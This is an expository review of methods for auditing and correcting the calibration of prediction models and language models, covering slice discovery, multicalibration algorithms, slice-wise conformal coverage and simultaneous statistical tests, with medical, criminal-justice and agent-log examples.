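Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, form slices without using any model's errors. Each slice, which they call a pocket, contains cases that are alike in the features that predict an outcome, such as death in hospital or the number of a patient's illnesses. To audit a model's predictions, they measure the mean of prediction minus outcome, which is positive when the predictions are too high on average.

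1. **Split the data.** Of the data, 40% is for fitting models, 30% for finding pockets and 30% for the audit. All patients from one hospital stay in the same part if the hospital is the unit of analysis.
2. **Measure similarity.** A random forest, here a set of 200 decision trees, learns to predict the outcome. Each tree sorts patients into leaves by a series of questions about their features. The similarity of two patients is the number of trees that put them in the same leaf.
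3. **Form pockets.** The method links two patients if each is among the 30 or so most similar to the other. An algorithm for finding communities in networks then divides the patients into pockets.
4. **Freeze the rule.** A new patient joins the pocket whose members are most similar on average. Patients who resemble no pocket, or fit two about equally well, stay unassigned.
5. **Audit.** For each pocket with enough data, the method reports the mean error and the difference in mean error between demographic groups, with intervals that allow for the number of pockets tested.

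Trees split mostly on features that help predict the outcome, so two patients who differ only in an irrelevant feature, such as the day of their last visit, will fall in the same leaf in most trees. A standard clustering algorithm would give the day of the visit as much weight as blood pressure.

The forest can obscure errors that vary with one strong predictor, because it splits on many features. Modenesi and colleagues therefore build a second set of pockets from a linear model, weighting each feature by the size of its coefficient. The combined audit uses both sets.

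### Tests with planted errors

In simulations, Modenesi and colleagues started from the true risk and shifted the predictions for some cases. They then compared groupings by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of flagged cases that were truly affected with the share of affected cases that the audit flagged.

When the shift affected one demographic group within a region, the combined audit located it better than the strongest alternative grouping in 15 of 17 scenarios, by 0.17 to 0.35. Neither method was clearly better in one scenario, which used hospital data with few pockets large enough to test. The alternative did better in the other, where the error was at one end of a feature whose low and high values both raise the risk.

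When the shift affected everyone in a region, the combined audit was best in 12 of 15 scenarios at the smaller of two error sizes and in 8 of 15 at the larger. For six of these scenarios, the table compares the combined audit with a grouping learned from the audited model's residuals (the differences between prediction and outcome).

| Location of the planted error | Combined audit, smaller error | Residuals, smaller error | Combined audit, larger error | Residuals, larger error |
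|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous outcome, feature that affects risk | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Continuous outcome, opposite errors that cancel overall | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Rare event, feature that affects risk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Continuous outcome, irrelevant feature | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Rare event, irrelevant feature | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Rare event, one end of a U-shaped feature | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

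The residual grouping improved greatly on the continuous outcomes when the error doubled. A small error is probably hard to learn from residuals because each residual is mostly noise, whereas the forest can form its pockets without detecting the error. But the forest isn't built to separate cases by a feature that doesn't affect the outcome, so an error tied to such a feature is spread thinly over many pockets.

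The count of 12 out of 15 depends on the choice of scenarios. Only two of the 15 had the error on an irrelevant feature, and the audit did worse in both at the smaller error size. Modenesi and colleagues caution that they compared ways of grouping within their own audit, not complete slice discovery systems such as Domino.

### What the pockets found in medical predictions

Modenesi and colleagues mainly applied their method to a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Earlier research had shown that the algorithm predicted costs rather than health, so it understated the needs of Black patients, who incurred lower costs at the same level of illness. Modenesi and colleagues converted its scores into predictions of how many chronic conditions each patient had, then audited those predictions on 48,784 synthetic records generated from the original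 data.

The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, almost exactly the observed 1.36, but they were wrong in all five forest pockets. They were too low by 0.78 conditions for people with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the records, and too high by 0.19 to 0.72 in the four healthier pockets. The worst error found with the linear pockets was for the sickest 3%, with 4.3 conditions predicted and 7.7 observed.

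The racial difference can also be split into two parts using the pockets. First, 49% of Black patients' records were in the high-blood-pressure pocket, where the score was too low for both groups, compared with 33% of white patients' records. Second, within that pocket, the score understated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. Correcting for the pocket alone would fix only the first part.

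The same pockets were then used to audit two other models. The model trained to predict costs was also wrong in these pockets. The model trained to predict illness had no detectable error in any of them, and the intervals excluded errors above 0.25 conditions in every forest pocket.

An audit of APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, found that its error varied between groups of patients. Overall, it predicted 11.0% mortality, and 8.1% of patients died. In a low-risk pocket with half of the patients, the prediction was more than double the actual rate (5.4% against 2.4%), while in a moderate-risk pocket it was nearly right (5.7% against 5.4%). The score was also too high for a pocket of mostly ventilated patients, but that finding would not pass the stricter test that the simulations suggest is needed. Two chest X-ray classifiers had no detectable overall error, but both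 underestimated the chance of fluid around the lung by 23 to 28 percentage points in a pocket of 3% of the images.

### Learning from residuals or from outcomes

Suppose several language models forecast the probability that a command will fail, and one of them is overconfident by 0.30 when file names are in Japanese. The language of a file name doesn't affect whether commands fail, so a forest trained on failures would not split on it. If 5% of the commands in each pocket have Japanese file names, the error adds only 0.015 to each pocket's gap. A method that learns from the model's residuals, such as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's, can find this slice because the residuals there are biased in one direction.

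Now suppose that commands often fail in synchronised folders and that every model slightly underestimates how often. The forest would separate these folders because they matter for the outcome, and could do so even if the models' errors were too small for a search of residuals to detect.

The two designs also differ in what an auditor must repeat when a model is updated. A field learned from one model's residuals describes only that model, so a new version needs a new search. With frozen pockets, the auditor can give the new version the same logged commands and compare its forecasts with the recorded outcomes, without rerunning the commands. The auditor can then compare the two versions' gaps in each pocket to see where the update helped and where it did harm.

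This works only if the outcome, such as whether the command failed, doesn't depend on the model. Whether the forecast was right does depend on the model, because two models can be right on different commands. A forest trained to predict whether one model's forecasts are right would produce pockets fitted to that model, and the auditor would have to build new pockets for the next model.

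## Multicalibration: calibration within many overlapping groups

Multicalibration requires a model's confidence to be approximately right in every slice of a specified family, whereas a search for overconfident slices produces a list of problems. The family might contain every action type, every environment and every stage of a task, so one deletion in a customer database belongs to at least three slices. An analyst could recalibrate each slice separately if none overlapped, but the deletion has only one confidence value, so correcting it for one slice also changes calibration in the others.

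*Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea as a fairness requirement. It limited the slices to those that a simple computation, such as a small decision tree, can identify. This addresses the earlier objection that any error can be called a slice containing one input.

### What multiaccuracy and multicalibration require

The weaker requirement, multiaccuracy, is that the confidence gap is zero in every slice of the family:

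mean of (c − y) in S = 0, for every S.

Multicalibration requires the same at each confidence level:

mean of (c − y) among members of S with confidence p = 0, for every S and every p.

In the earlier slice, half the predictions have confidence 0.95, half have 0.45, and 70% of each half are right. The overall gap is zero, so the slice satisfies multiaccuracy, but it fails multicalibration because the gap is +0.25 at confidence 0.95 and −0.25 at confidence 0.45.

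Multicalibration also limits silent failures. If it holds exactly, the error rate among predictions with confidence t or higher is at most 1 − t in every declared slice. For example, if predictions with confidence below 0.9 go to review, at most 10% of the predictions that skip review are wrong in any declared slice.

Real systems can only satisfy an approximate version. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, average the squared gap over the confidence levels in a slice,

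K(S) = Σ P(c = p | S) × gap(S, p)², summed over p,

and require K(S) < α / P(S), where P(S) is the slice's share of the data and α is a tolerance. Dividing by P(S) makes the requirement looser for small slices. With α = 0.0001, the typical gap can be at most 0.01 over the whole data set, but 0.1 in a slice with 1% of the predictions. Rare actions therefore get the weakest guarantee.

### The audit and why it can be hard

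Call each pair of a slice and a confidence level a cell. An audit looks for the cell with the largest value of

P(S and c = p) × gap(S, p)².

A computer can check the 400 cells formed by 40 slices and 10 confidence levels almost instantly. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), the preprint of the 2018 paper, gives an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of slices. But some families are too large to check one slice at a time, such as the about 7 × 10²⁰ combinations of conditions on 20 columns in the earlier example.

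For large families of groups, Hebert-Johnson and colleagues show that the problem has the same difficulty as weak agnostic learning, in which a learner receives labelled examples and a family of rules. If some rule in the family predicts the labels noticeably better than guessing, the learner must return a predictor that also beats guessing, though perhaps by less. "Agnostic" means no rule needs to fit the labels perfectly.

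An auditor can use a good learning algorithm to find miscalibrated slices. For example, the auditor can train it on all predictions with confidence 0.8, using the error c − y as the label. Membership in a slice with a large calibration gap helps predict this error, so the algorithm can find evidence of such a slice without trying them all.

Conversely, an algorithm that can always produce a multicalibrated forecaster also solves the learning problem. Suppose half of all labels are 1, and some rule in the family predicts them slightly better than guessing. A forecaster that always reports 0.5 would have a calibration gap on the slice that the rule picks out. A multicalibrated forecaster must therefore sometimes report other values, and those deviations from 0.5 help to predict the labels.

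For some natural families of slices, including those defined by combinations of many conditions, no known algorithm can always find a miscalibrated slice in a reasonable time when one exists. Auditors therefore use methods that often work, such as decision trees. If such a method finds nothing in a very large family, the family may still contain a miscalibrated slice.

### Correcting one cell at a time

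Iterative grouped histogram binning (IGHB) turns the audit into a correction. Detommaso and colleagues describe it as a variant of the original 2018 algorithm:

1. Round every confidence to a grid with steps of about α.
2. Compute K(S) for every slice, and stop if all of them are within the tolerance.
3. Find the cell with the largest value, and shift the confidence of its members to the cell's accuracy.
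4. Round again and return to step 2.

In the example of reading and deleting files, all 1,000 predictions have confidence 0.80. Let the family contain two slices, "deleting files" and "all predictions", and let α = 0.01.

| Stage | Confidence for deletions | Confidence for reads | Worst cell | Value of that cell | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | Deletions at 0.80 | 0.01125 | 0.16 |
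| After round 1 | 0.65 | 0.80 | All predictions at 0.80 | 0.01125 | 0.14875 |
| After round 2 | 0.65 | 0.95 | None | 0 | 0.1375 |

At first, "all predictions" has no gap, but the deletions have a gap of +0.15 and make up half the data, so their cell has a value of 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125. After the algorithm lowers the predictions for deletions to 0.65, only the reads remain at 0.80, so the gap for "all predictions" at that level becomes −0.15. The algorithm then raises the predictions for reads to 0.95, although nobody declared "reading files" as a slice.

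Each correction lowers the Brier score by the value of the cell. The mean squared error in a cell is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared gap, and the correction removes the squared gap. The two rounds together lower the Brier score by 0.0225, which is the whole grouping loss.

This also explains why the algorithm must stop. If a slice exceeds the tolerance, its excess is spread over about 1/α confidence levels, so at least one cell has a value of roughly α². Rounding can undo part of the improvement in the score, but the score can't fall below zero. Detommaso and colleagues bound the number of rounds at fewer than 4/α². For α = 0.01, the bound is 40,000 rounds, though the example took two.

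Adding a slice to the family can make the final result worse. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give an example with three equally common inputs. Their true chances of a positive outcome are 1, 0 and 0.6, and the forecasts are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only slice contains the first two inputs and the tolerance is a loose 0.2, the algorithm corrects both and leaves the third unchanged.

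If we add a slice that contains every input, the most valuable correction is to move the first and third inputs together from 0.2 to 0.8. They then have the same confidence as the second input, whose true chance is zero. The errors partly cancel, so both slices are within the tolerance and the algorithm stops. The avoidable part of the Brier score falls from 0.48 to 0.24, but without the extra slice it would have fallen to 0.05.

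### Overfitting in small cells

The algorithm estimates each cell's accuracy from data, and cells can be small. Suppose a perfectly calibrated cell contains 20 predictions with confidence 0.8. If the algorithm shifts the confidence to the measured accuracy, the cell's Brier score falls by 0.008 on average on the data used for the correction and rises by 0.008 on average on new data. Such errors accumulate over hundreds of cells and many rounds.

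Detommaso and colleagues change the algorithm in several ways to prevent this, and call the result iterative grouped linear binning (IGLB):

- **Larger cells.** A cell contains all members of a slice with confidence at or above p, or all those at or below p, in place of those at exactly p. The cells "at or above p" are the predictions that would skip review at a threshold of p.
- **Sloped corrections.** Confidence now varies within a cell, so the algorithm fits a straight line on the log-odds scale instead of adding a constant.
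- **Early stopping.** The algorithm stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer falls, or when the next cell to correct is too small.

A simpler alternative, which aims only for multiaccuracy, is to fit a logistic regression whose inputs are the original confidence and one yes-or-no feature for each slice. With 40 slices, the regression has about 40 parameters, so it is less likely to overfit.

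### Building slices for text

Detommaso and colleagues, who studied language models' confidence in their answers to questions, build slices for text in two ways. They compute an embedding of each question and cluster similar questions. They also use self-annotation, in which they ask a language model yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether it concerns mathematics or needs at least high-school knowledge. Each yes-or-no question defines a slice, and the slices can overlap. These slices are easier to interpret than clusters, but they require extra model calls on every new input, because a correction can only be applied when the input's slices are known.

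The experiments used four language models and six question sets. The initial confidence was the probability that the model assigned to "True" over "False" when asked whether its answer was correct. The table gives Brier scores averaged over the four models, using clusters as slices. "Scaling" fits one line on the log-odds scale to all the data and uses no slices.

| Question set | Uncorrected | IGHB | IGLB | Multiaccuracy | Scaling |
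|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.242 | 0.243 | 0.246 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.252 | 0.225 | 0.224 | 0.228 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.305 | 0.202 | 0.205 | 0.204 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.190 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.198 | 0.201 |

IGHB did worse than plain scaling on every set, which fits the concern about overfitting. IGLB avoided the problem, but it beat scaling by at most about 0.004. Most of the improvement came from correcting the average.

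On MathQA, the average confidence may have been the only thing the methods could correct. Reporting the overall accuracy for every answer would score about 0.173, the same as the three best methods, so the original confidence probably carried almost no information about which answers were right.

The advantage within topics was also modest. Detommaso and colleagues formed slices by self-annotation and measured the squared calibration error on 16 subject areas of MMLU that the correction had not used as slices. IGLB had a lower error than scaling on all 16, but by less than 0.005 on 12 of them. The largest difference was for security, where the error was 0.024 with IGLB and 0.038 with scaling.

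### Slices from the reasoning trace

Topics may be the wrong way to define slices. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and Fedorova and colleagues define slices using this text, called the reasoning trace. Like Detommaso and colleagues, they study confidence in answers rather than in predicted consequences.

Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, answered questions from four benchmarks. Clustering the questions produced 27 to 42 overlapping topic slices per benchmark. For the reasoning slices, a larger model, Gemma4-31B, read each trace without seeing the question or the correct answer. It then answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the trace expresses uncertainty, retracts an earlier claim, or treats at least two answers as plausible.

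Fedorova and colleagues applied IGHB with topic slices, then looked at new computer security questions where the corrected confidence was between 0.7 and 0.8. This cell looked well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But where the trace presented several answers as plausible, accuracy was 50.0% at a mean confidence of 75.6%. For the remaining responses, accuracy was 90.6% at a mean confidence of 76.4%. This is the same pattern as in the example of reading and deleting files, here in real data. The two groups contain only about 34 and 53 responses, and the researchers chose this topic as an illustration, so the true difference may be smaller.

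The results for whole benchmarks are more reliable. The table gives Brier scores after IGHB correction, measured on 2,938 to 4,126 new questions per benchmark.

| Slices used for the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One slice with all responses | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
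| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning slices to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and by 11.3 to 15.0% on the other benchmarks. On the first three benchmarks, the topics contributed almost nothing once the reasoning slices were included. Topics mattered more than reasoning on PopQA, where the model answered only 21% of the questions correctly.

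Adding the reasoning slices to the topic slices made the forecasts more accurate overall, but did not consistently reduce error in the worst topic. The worst topic's squared calibration error went from 0.066 to 0.058 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.046 to 0.066 on TriviaQA. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.02, so neither change is clear.

Part of the benefit is possible without a second model. Fedorova and colleagues also built slices from the length of the trace and the frequency of words such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". These slices gave roughly 60% of the improvement on the first three benchmarks and little on PopQA.

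The method also doesn't assume that the trace faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. A property of the text only has to correlate with errors in the model's confidence, which an analyst can measure directly. But the corrections may no longer apply if a later version of the model writes differently.

### Carrying a correction over to new data

A multicalibration guarantee applies to inputs like those used to fit the correction. Fedorova and colleagues tested the correction on different inputs by fitting it on one benchmark and applying it to another, in all 12 combinations.

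Corrections based on topics made the Brier score worse than no correction in three of the 12 combinations. The largest increase, from 0.233 to 0.432, came from applying a correction learned on PopQA to MMLU. The model answered 21% of PopQA questions correctly and 83% of MMLU questions, so this correction lowers confidence far too much on MMLU. Using reasoning slices alone gave a score of 0.240 for the same combination. Using topics and reasoning slices together gave a better score than topics alone in all 12 combinations, and reasoning slices alone did better than the two together in 11.

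One likely reason is that a question about the reasoning trace keeps its meaning on a new benchmark, while a topic cluster may fit none of the new benchmark's items. But even the reasoning slices did worse when transferred than when fitted on the target benchmark. The correction fitted on MMLU and applied to PopQA left a score of 0.245, compared with 0.125 when fitted on PopQA.

### Long texts and prediction sets

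Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, had two language models write biographies of 8,541 people. Because a long text can be partly right, they split each biography into separate claims and used a language model to check the claims. They formed 77 overlapping slices from the people's attributes, such as sex, and from pairs of attributes.

For one of the models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the confidence in a claim was the share of repeated biographies that contained it. After ordinary recalibration, the squared calibration error was 0.00022 over all claims and 0.058 in the worst slice, about 263 times as much. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it uses squared errors and divides by a number close to zero. Taking square roots gives a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.015 overall and 0.24 in the worst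 slice, which is still serious.

IGHB reduced the typical gap in the worst slice to about 0.12, and the logistic regression for multiaccuracy reduced it to about 0.08. The regression did better on this measure of multicalibration even though it is designed to meet only the weaker requirement, multiaccuracy. It also had the lowest error in the worst slice for both models and all three sources of confidence that Liu and Wu tried.

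A reader may care more about whether everything in a biography is true. Conformal prediction can delete doubtful claims, with the aim that every remaining claim is right in, say, 90% of biographies. For each biography in a calibration set, the analyst finds the lowest confidence threshold that would remove all the false claims. With 99 biographies, using the 90th smallest of these thresholds gives the 90% guarantee for new biographies of the same kind.

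The guarantee, called coverage, is again an average. It could hold for 95% of biographies of men and 80% of biographies of women. Coverage by slice requires 90% in every declared slice:

P(all remaining claims are right | S) = 0.9, for every S.

The algorithm resembles IGHB. It starts with the common threshold, finds the slice with the largest size-weighted squared coverage error, and gives that slice a new threshold computed from its own biographies. It repeats this until the results stop improving. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a regression that predicts the right threshold from the claims' confidences and the slices a biography belongs to.

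Ordinary conformal prediction had almost no coverage error overall, but in some settings its coverage within slices missed the target by an average of 0.1. The versions that use slices reduced this error for both language models and every source of confidence, but by less than multicalibration reduced calibration error. Liu and Wu suggest that smaller calibration sets may be partly responsible, because a biography with 30 claims provides 30 data points for calibration but only one for coverage. Small groups caused the same difficulty in Rafe and Das's survey study, where separate thresholds made coverage less even.

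### Failures outside the declared family

The guarantee covers only the declared slices, so a family of action types would still miss the failed deletions in synchronised folders.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that failures on slices can't be fixed completely, because nearly any imperfect predictor fails on some slice, even if that slice is only the set of its own errors.

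An analyst can still specify a much larger family of slices by listing features instead of individual slices. *MCGrad* (2025) presents a method that takes such a list and repeatedly fits gradient-boosted decision trees, which are sequences of small trees that each correct the errors left by the ones before. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a combination of conditions on the features, so fitting the trees finds slices and corrects the model's predictions on them at the same time.

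A larger family of groups needs little extra data, at least for an audit that weights each group's error by the group's size. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, derive an error bound that grows with the square root of log(2 × number of cells) / n, where n is the number of examples from each source. Going from 400 cells to 400,000 requires only about twice as much data for the same bound. Rare slices remain a problem, because a large gap in a tiny slice adds little to the weighted error.

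### When ordinary recalibration is enough

Multicalibration takes more data and computation than ordinary recalibration, and it doesn't always give a better result. Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two text data sets. They defined slices, such as demographic groups, and compared the calibration error in the worst slice.

On the tabular data, the algorithms did not improve simple neural networks. This may be because a network could lower its training loss by correcting its errors on any slice it can represent, so a well-trained network may have few such errors left. Holding back data for multicalibration also leaves less for training.

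The multicalibration algorithms' results depended heavily on their settings, and poor settings led to overfitting. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset on the log-odds scale, sometimes did nearly as well and has no settings to choose. Isotonic regression, which fits an increasing function, also sometimes did nearly as well. Multicalibration was more useful for models that were poorly calibrated to begin with and for large image and language models.

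*MCGrad* reports a more favourable result from Meta, which uses the method on hundreds of models. In live comparisons, the method did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models, and Meta adopted it for those 24. This is compatible with the results of Hansen and colleagues, who also found that multicalibration works best with large amounts of data, since Meta's system makes over a million predictions per second. But the result comes from the method's developers, and an auditor with 2,000 logged actions can't use it to predict how well the method will work for them.

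A later comparison by Futami and Ishida supports the cautious view. In it, correction didn't always reduce multicalibration error, even with full labels, partly because the original errors were often small. Platt scaling again performed competitively.

In the experiments on language models, using clusters of questions added little to plain scaling, while using reasoning slices clearly improved on a single correction for all responses. The benefit depends on how much grouping loss the slices reveal. An analyst can estimate this loss on held-out data before deciding whether to use the more complicated method.

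### Correcting confidence with few labels

Every method described so far requires labels showing which predictions were right. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that a language model could supply missing labels, but warn that its judgments may differ from people's. Futami and Ishida show that an auditor can sometimes work with incomplete labels, without using a language model to fill in the rest.

Suppose the auditor of the file example has a random sample of predictions known to be right and a larger log with no outcomes. The auditor also knows that 80% of all predictions are right. Deletions make up 50% of the log but only 40.6% of the correct predictions. The accuracy for deletions is then

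0.80 × 0.406 / 0.50 = 0.65.

The calculation recovers the gap of +0.15 without any labelled wrong predictions. It works for every cell, and the results can replace the usual gaps in an algorithm like IGHB. Futami and Ishida also treat a case where no individual prediction has a label. The auditor then needs two logs with different, known shares of correct predictions.

In tests on four tabular data sets with the labels hidden, the estimates from both of these settings were mostly close to those from full labels. Estimates were less reliable in a third setting, where each positive example comes with its probability of being positive, probably because another model had to estimate those probabilities. Corrections based on incomplete labels often reduced the true multicalibration error, especially for models that were also trained on incomplete labels and started with larger errors.

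The method is most vulnerable to errors in the known shares. If the auditor believed that 90% of all predictions were right, the estimated accuracy for deletions would be 0.73, and half the gap would disappear. The correct predictions must also be a random sample. If people mostly confirm successes that are easy to check, the estimate for every hard-to-check slice will be too low. The method also requires outcomes that are either right or wrong, so it can't yet handle forecasts with several possible results.

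## Testing whether a discovered slice is real

Suppose a search of an agent's log returns 50 predictions about deleting files, all made with confidence 0.8, and only 32 were right. An analyst reads them and names the slice "deletions in log folders". The low accuracy may be luck. The slice may also be real but badly named, if the agent predicts most other deletions in log folders correctly. A test on new data can rule out luck, but the analyst has to look at those other deletions to check the name.

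### Separate data for searching and testing

As calculated earlier, a calibrated agent would do this badly on only about 0.6% of such slices, but a search through 200 slices would find about one by luck. Because the search picked this slice for its low accuracy, testing it on the same 50 predictions would make luck look like an unlikely explanation.

The standard remedy is to split the log in two before searching. The analyst looks for slices in one part, writes down a rule for each, and measures the confidence gap on the other part. If the slice arose by chance, about 40 of 50 new predictions should be right. Testing on half the log makes the intervals about 1.4 times as wide as testing on all of it.

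All of a task's predictions must go in the same part of the split. If a broken server spoils ten predictions in one task and five land in each part, the test will confirm a slice that came from a single accident. This is why Modenesi and colleagues keep each hospital's patients together. They also fix the settings and the rule for what to test before reading the audit outcomes. They label their results on the local errors of the intensive-care score exploratory because they had already read those outcomes for another comparison.

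### Bounds that hold for every slice at once

With 20 slices to test, separate 95% intervals will often produce a false alarm even on new data. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, compute bounds that hold for all slices together. Their method works for the mean of almost any measure, and with c − y as the measure, it bounds the confidence gap:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, and compute the gap in every slice.
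2. Subtract the original gap from each new one, rescale the differences so that tiny slices don't dominate, and record the largest.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
4. Subtract that value, scaled for each slice's size, from the slice's original gap to get a lower bound.

In large samples, there is a 95% chance that every bound is correct. A lower bound above zero confirms that the model is overconfident on that slice. The same procedure gives upper bounds, and an upper bound below 0.05 certifies that the slice's gap is smaller than 0.05.

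These bounds also let the analyst avoid splitting the data. If the analyst declares every slice the search could return, the bounds cover whichever one it does return. In one example, Cherian and Candès had 4,000 data points and a model whose prediction intervals should contain the right answer 90% of the time. They bounded this rate over 1,275 overlapping ranges of an input that ran from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the rate was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2.

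The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In simulations where all the bounds should have held in 90% of trials, they held in 81 to 87% with 100 or 200 examples and in about 87 to 91% with 800 or 1,600.

Certifying a bad slice as safe does more harm than flagging a good one for a second look, so Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flags. They limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the slices' p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that satisfies

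p-value number k ≤ k × (allowed rate) / (number of slices).

When many slices are tested, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of flagged slices that are false discoveries. It ranks the slices from smallest p-value to largest and gives each a limit, which is the allowed rate times the slice's rank divided by the number of slices. It then finds the last slice whose p-value is within its limit and flags that slice and all those before it. Suppose 20 slices are tested and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, with the rest above 0.1. At an allowed rate of 10%, the limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure flags three slices. Flagging only slices with p-values below 0.005 would hold the chance of even one false flag to at most 10%, but it would flag only two.

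An audit using this method examined COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. It looked for groups where the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk was more than five percentage points above average. Earlier work had found this problem among African-American defendants. The audit found it mainly among younger African-American defendants, and flagged nearly every group under 25.

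The proof covers slices that don't overlap, and overlapping slices if the measure is always 0 or 1. Errors above the review threshold meet this 0-or-1 condition, but c − y does not when confidence varies. Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work more widely. In their tests on income data, the share of false flags stayed below the limit even where the assumptions failed.

### Several predictions from one task

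These methods assume that the predictions are independent. If an agent misunderstands how a server is configured, its predictions about that server may all fail together. When each task contributes m predictions, and the errors c − y of any two from the same task have correlation r, the variance of the mean error is larger than for independent predictions by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

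design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

The formula comes from counting pairs. If each of m errors has variance v, the variance of their sum is mv plus rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which equals mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]. Dividing the number of predictions by the design effect gives the number of independent predictions that would be equally informative. The table shows the result for a slice of 500 predictions with r = 0.3.

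| Tasks | Predictions per task | Design effect | Equivalent independent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 227 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.7 | 135 |
| 10 | 50 | 15.7 | 32 |

Suppose the slice with 50 tasks has an accuracy of about 0.8 and a confidence gap of 0.05. Treating the predictions as independent gives a standard error of 0.018, so the gap is 2.8 standard errors and looks like clear overconfidence. The correct standard error is 0.034, which makes the gap only 1.5 standard errors, and that could easily be chance.

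Making tasks longer adds little information. With 50 tasks and r = 0.3, the slice can never provide more information than about 167 independent predictions (50 / 0.3), however long the tasks are. The formula is useful for planning how many tasks to log, but an analyst who tests the slice by resampling whole tasks doesn't need to know r.

### Minimum support and resampling by unit

The audit of Modenesi and colleagues combines simultaneous intervals with resampling by unit, where a unit is a hospital or anything else whose records may resemble each other. They test a pocket only if it has at least 100 observations. If the outcome is an event such as death, the model's own predictions must also imply at least ten events and ten non-events. When hospitals are the units, the pocket must draw on at least 15 of them, with no hospital supplying more than 20% of the data, and must contain at least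 ten "effective hospitals":

effective hospitals = (Σ nₕ)² / Σ nₕ²,

where nₕ is the number of observations from hospital h. This equals the number of independent observations if errors within a hospital are perfectly correlated. For an agent, 200 predictions from 20 tasks look like ample data, but if one task supplies 105 of them and the other 19 supply five each, the slice contains only about 3.5 effective tasks.

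None of these conditions depends on the audit outcomes, so an analyst can't drop a pocket because its result was unwelcome. Pockets that fail the conditions stay in the report as "untested", and the method never merges them to make a test possible. In the intensive-care data, the pocket of neurological patients went untested because one hospital supplied more than 20% of it. Hispanic and white patients couldn't be compared because the Hispanic patients were so concentrated that their effective number of hospitals was about four.

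To compute the intervals, the method divides each pocket's mean error by a standard error that allows for correlation within units. It then simulates data in which no pocket has a real error. In each of 4,999 rounds, it draws one random weight per unit, multiplies all of that unit's residuals by that weight, and records the largest standardised error in any pocket. A high percentile of these maxima replaces the usual 1.96 in the intervals. The audit flags a pocket if its interval excludes zero.

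An unflagged pocket may be well calibrated, or its interval may just be too wide to reveal an error. The audit therefore also reports the share of observations in tested pockets whose whole interval lies within a chosen tolerance. For one model that predicts deaths in intensive care, the interval in the low-risk pocket ruled out an average error of more than 1.1 percentage points in either direction.

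In simulations with independent observations and no planted error, the combined audit flagged something in 3.1 to 5.3% of runs, close to the 5% target. But with 150 units of unequal size and strong dependence within them, the rate rose to 9.1%. Modenesi and colleagues estimate that this case needs a significance level of about 0.0025 for each set of pockets, instead of the 0.0125 they used. At the stricter level, the earlier finding about low-risk patients is still significant (p = 0.0002), but the one about ventilated patients is not (p = 0.012). An audit of an agent log with 150 tasks of very different lengths could also produce too many false positives, even if it resamples by task.

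### Testing for errors along chosen features

An analyst can also run one test for errors anywhere in a set of slices. Dey and colleagues designed such a test for language models that give several answers to each prompt. For each prompt j, it computes

aⱼ = average of (c − y) × Φ(z) over the prompt's answers,

where Φ(z) is a list of numbers that describes an answer, such as a 1 for each slice it belongs to and a 0 for the others. The test statistic is the average product aⱼ · aₖ over all pairs of different prompts. A kernel is a function that computes the product Φ(z) · Φ(z′) directly, which makes it possible to use very long lists of features.

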